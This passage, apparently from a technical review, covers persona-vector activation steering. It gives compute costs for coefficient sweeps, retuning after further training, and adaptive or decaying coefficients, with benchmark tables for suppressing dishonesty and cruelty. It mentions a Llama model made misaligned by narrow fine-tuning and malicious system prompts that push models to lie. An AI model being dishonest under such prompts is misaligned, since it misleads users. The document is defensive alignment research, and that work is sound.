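Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings using the same 112 honesty scenarios and 40 compassion prompts on which they report scores. Because they had 80 layers and five fixed coefficients to choose from, their best scores may be somewhat inflated. They argue that the differences between layers were large compared with the variation at any one setting, which would limit the inflation. The selective versions of their honesty steering also worked on separate benchmarks.

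### What a sweep costs

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports the computing resources needed to test 30 settings for one trait (five layers with six coefficients each) on a single Nvidia processor.

| Model and processor | Input tokens | Output tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, H100 | 5,383 | 186,926 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, H100, shortened responses | 8,868 | 25,271 | 3.0 |
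| gpt-oss-20b, H200 | 17,020 | 167,736 | 12.6 |

Zeng and colleagues think testing different settings takes too much compute to repeat whenever a model changes. For Qwen3-8B, each setting took about 19 minutes and produced about 6,200 tokens. At 300 tokens per response, that is about 20 responses, a tenth of the 200 in the standard persona evaluation.

A sweep can probably be done in fewer hours. The Qwen sweep produced about five tokens per second, and an H100 can generate text from an 8-billion-parameter model far faster when it processes many prompts at once. Someone with more efficient software can better estimate the time they need from the number of tokens.

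Testing ten random control vectors at each of the 25 settings with a non-zero coefficient would add 250 tests to the sweep, or about 80 hours at the same speed. Choosing a few candidates first and running the controls only on those takes less time.

Limiting the search to one layer saves even more time. Testing eight coefficients at a single layer would take about two and a half hours at the speed of the Qwen sweep. To save time, Herbster and colleagues also suggest testing mainly the middle layers, using the same range of coefficients for every trait, and running the sweep on a small set of prompts. Reusing the range worked for them because they scaled each vector to the distance between the two groups of responses. Reuse would work less well for unit-length vectors, where the same coefficient can be small for one trait and large for another.

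### Retuning after further training

A coefficient that works for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Training can change the norm of the activations, which makes the same subtraction larger or smaller relative to them. It can also change the direction that represents the trait and how strongly the model shows the trait before any subtraction.

Setting the coefficient as a fraction of the new model's activation length addresses only the first problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this when they applied vectors from the base model to three successive chat versions of OLMo-3. The first was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second also on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization), and the third also on tasks with checkable solutions.

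The vectors' effect still changed between versions. It changed unevenly across traits after the first stage, fell most after preference training, and fell slightly further after the last stage. These experiments added the vectors, so they show that the right coefficient can change but not whether subtraction would need a larger or smaller one.

A steering vector and its settings may still work after a model is narrowly fine-tuned. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, chose the settings on that model, and applied both to a copy that had become misaligned after training on risky financial data. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model stays honest when the prompt pushes it to lie. The harmful training had lowered the score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Their two selective steering methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, close to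 the 81.2% and 75.5% the same methods had reached on the ordinary model.

This is encouraging for reuse, but it involved one fine-tuned model and methods that adjust to each token, which a fixed coefficient does not. After any further training, a developer should at least remeasure the activation length, rescale the coefficient to the same relative dose, and test that value along with one smaller and one larger. If the trait score or coherence has changed noticeably, the developer needs to run a new sweep and probably extract a new vector.

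### Coefficients that vary within a response

No single coefficient suits every prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting it to the context. Zhu and Zhu compared several kinds of varying coefficient with a constant one on OLMo 3 7B. In the formulas below, cᵢ is the coefficient at token i, counting from i = 0 at the last token of the prompt.

One method, adaptive activation steering, uses a probe, which is a small classifier that reads an activation and estimates whether it shows the wanted behaviour. If p is the probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, then

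cᵢ = A × (1 − p + β)

where A and β are constants. Activations that already show the wanted behaviour get a small push, and the others get a large one. For suppression, the wanted behaviour would be the absence of the trait. With A = 2 and β = 0, an activation with p = 0.1 would get a coefficient of 1.8, and one with p = 0.9 would get 0.2.

Dynamic activation composition looks at the next-token probabilities instead. At every step, the model computes them once without steering and once with the largest allowed coefficient, c_max. The coefficient is then

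cᵢ = min(KL, c_max)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ p(z) × log( p(z) / q(z) )

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering and q(z) is its probability with steering. The sum covers only the tokens that are reasonably likely in either case, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two such tokens, with unsteered probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. KL is about 0.18 if steering changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, and about 1.5 if it changes them to 0.05 and 0.95.

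The method therefore steers hardest where steering changes the model's predictions most, but that change may come from damaging the text rather than removing the trait. If c_max is large enough to produce nonsense, KL will be large and the coefficient will be close to c_max. Someone still has to choose c_max carefully, and computing the extra set of probabilities slows every step.

The simplest methods reduce the coefficient on a fixed schedule:

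- Linear decay: cᵢ = c₀ × max(1 − i/K, 0), which reaches zero after K tokens.
- Exponential decay: cᵢ = c₀ × e^(−i/τ), which never quite reaches zero.
- Prefix steering: cᵢ = c₀ for the first k tokens and 0 afterwards.

Zhu and Zhu used τ = 128, so the exponential coefficient falls to 37% of its starting value after 128 tokens and 14% after 256. These schedules rely on the first words of a response shaping the rest.

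Zhu and Zhu compared the methods on safety, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. They plotted control against accuracy and did not report a single figure for the gain over a constant coefficient. Steering only the first one or five tokens generally preserved more accuracy than steering every token. The constant, decaying and adaptive coefficients gave more control on several tasks, but none consistently beat steering only the first tokens on both control and accuracy.

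The comparison may have been unfair to the alternatives. The coarse grid of strengths could have disadvantaged the constant coefficient. Zhu and Zhu took the constants for the two adaptive methods (A = 12, β = 0 and c_max = 2) from the original papers, and different values might have suited OLMo better.

More importantly for persona vectors, these tests were all attempts to bring out a behaviour rather than suppress one. A refusal may continue by itself once the model has written "Sorry". But a system prompt that calls for cruelty stays in the context for the whole response, so the trait could return as soon as the subtraction stops.

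### Adjusting the push to each token

Herbster and colleagues did test varying coefficients on suppression, with their two selective methods. In terms of subtracting a trait, let r be the component along the trait's direction, m the boundary, and u the persona vector scaled to a length of 1. If r is greater than m, then

target method: h' = h − (r − s)·u

mirror method: h' = h − 2α(r − m)·u

Both methods leave an activation unchanged unless it is over the boundary. The target method moves every activation over the boundary to the same value s, the average component without the trait minus α standard deviations. With α = 1, the mirror method moves the activation to the point equally far on the other side of the boundary. The next table compares both methods with a fixed subtraction of 5, using invented numbers with m = 4, s = 1 and α = 1 for the mirror method.

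| Component before | Fixed subtraction | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 |

The table below shows results for Llama-3.3-70B with all three methods applied to both the prompt and the response. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence in honesty tests | Compassion | Coherence in compassion tests |
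|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The selective methods did not suppress the traits better than a well-chosen fixed coefficient. The target method gained 2 points for honesty and lost 3 for compassion, while the mirror method lost 13 and 7. But the selective methods had smaller benchmark losses, and their coherence in the compassion tests was 4 and 8 points higher. Both also worked over a wider range of settings, so a poor choice of coefficient does less harm.

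Steering only the response, rather than all tokens, changed the results far more than the choice of method did. With the same layer and fixed coefficient, honesty fell from 75 to 38 and compassion from 78 to 62. The malicious system prompt evidently keeps much of its influence when the vector isn't subtracted from the prompt's own tokens. A coefficient chosen while steering all tokens would therefore work poorly for steering the response alone, and the one-token methods could be even weaker against such a prompt.

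The selective methods still need their own sweeps. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues chose α = 36 for the target method and α = 4 for the mirror method, each the largest value they tried. When the best result is at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond it. Larger values might have given both methods higher honesty scores.
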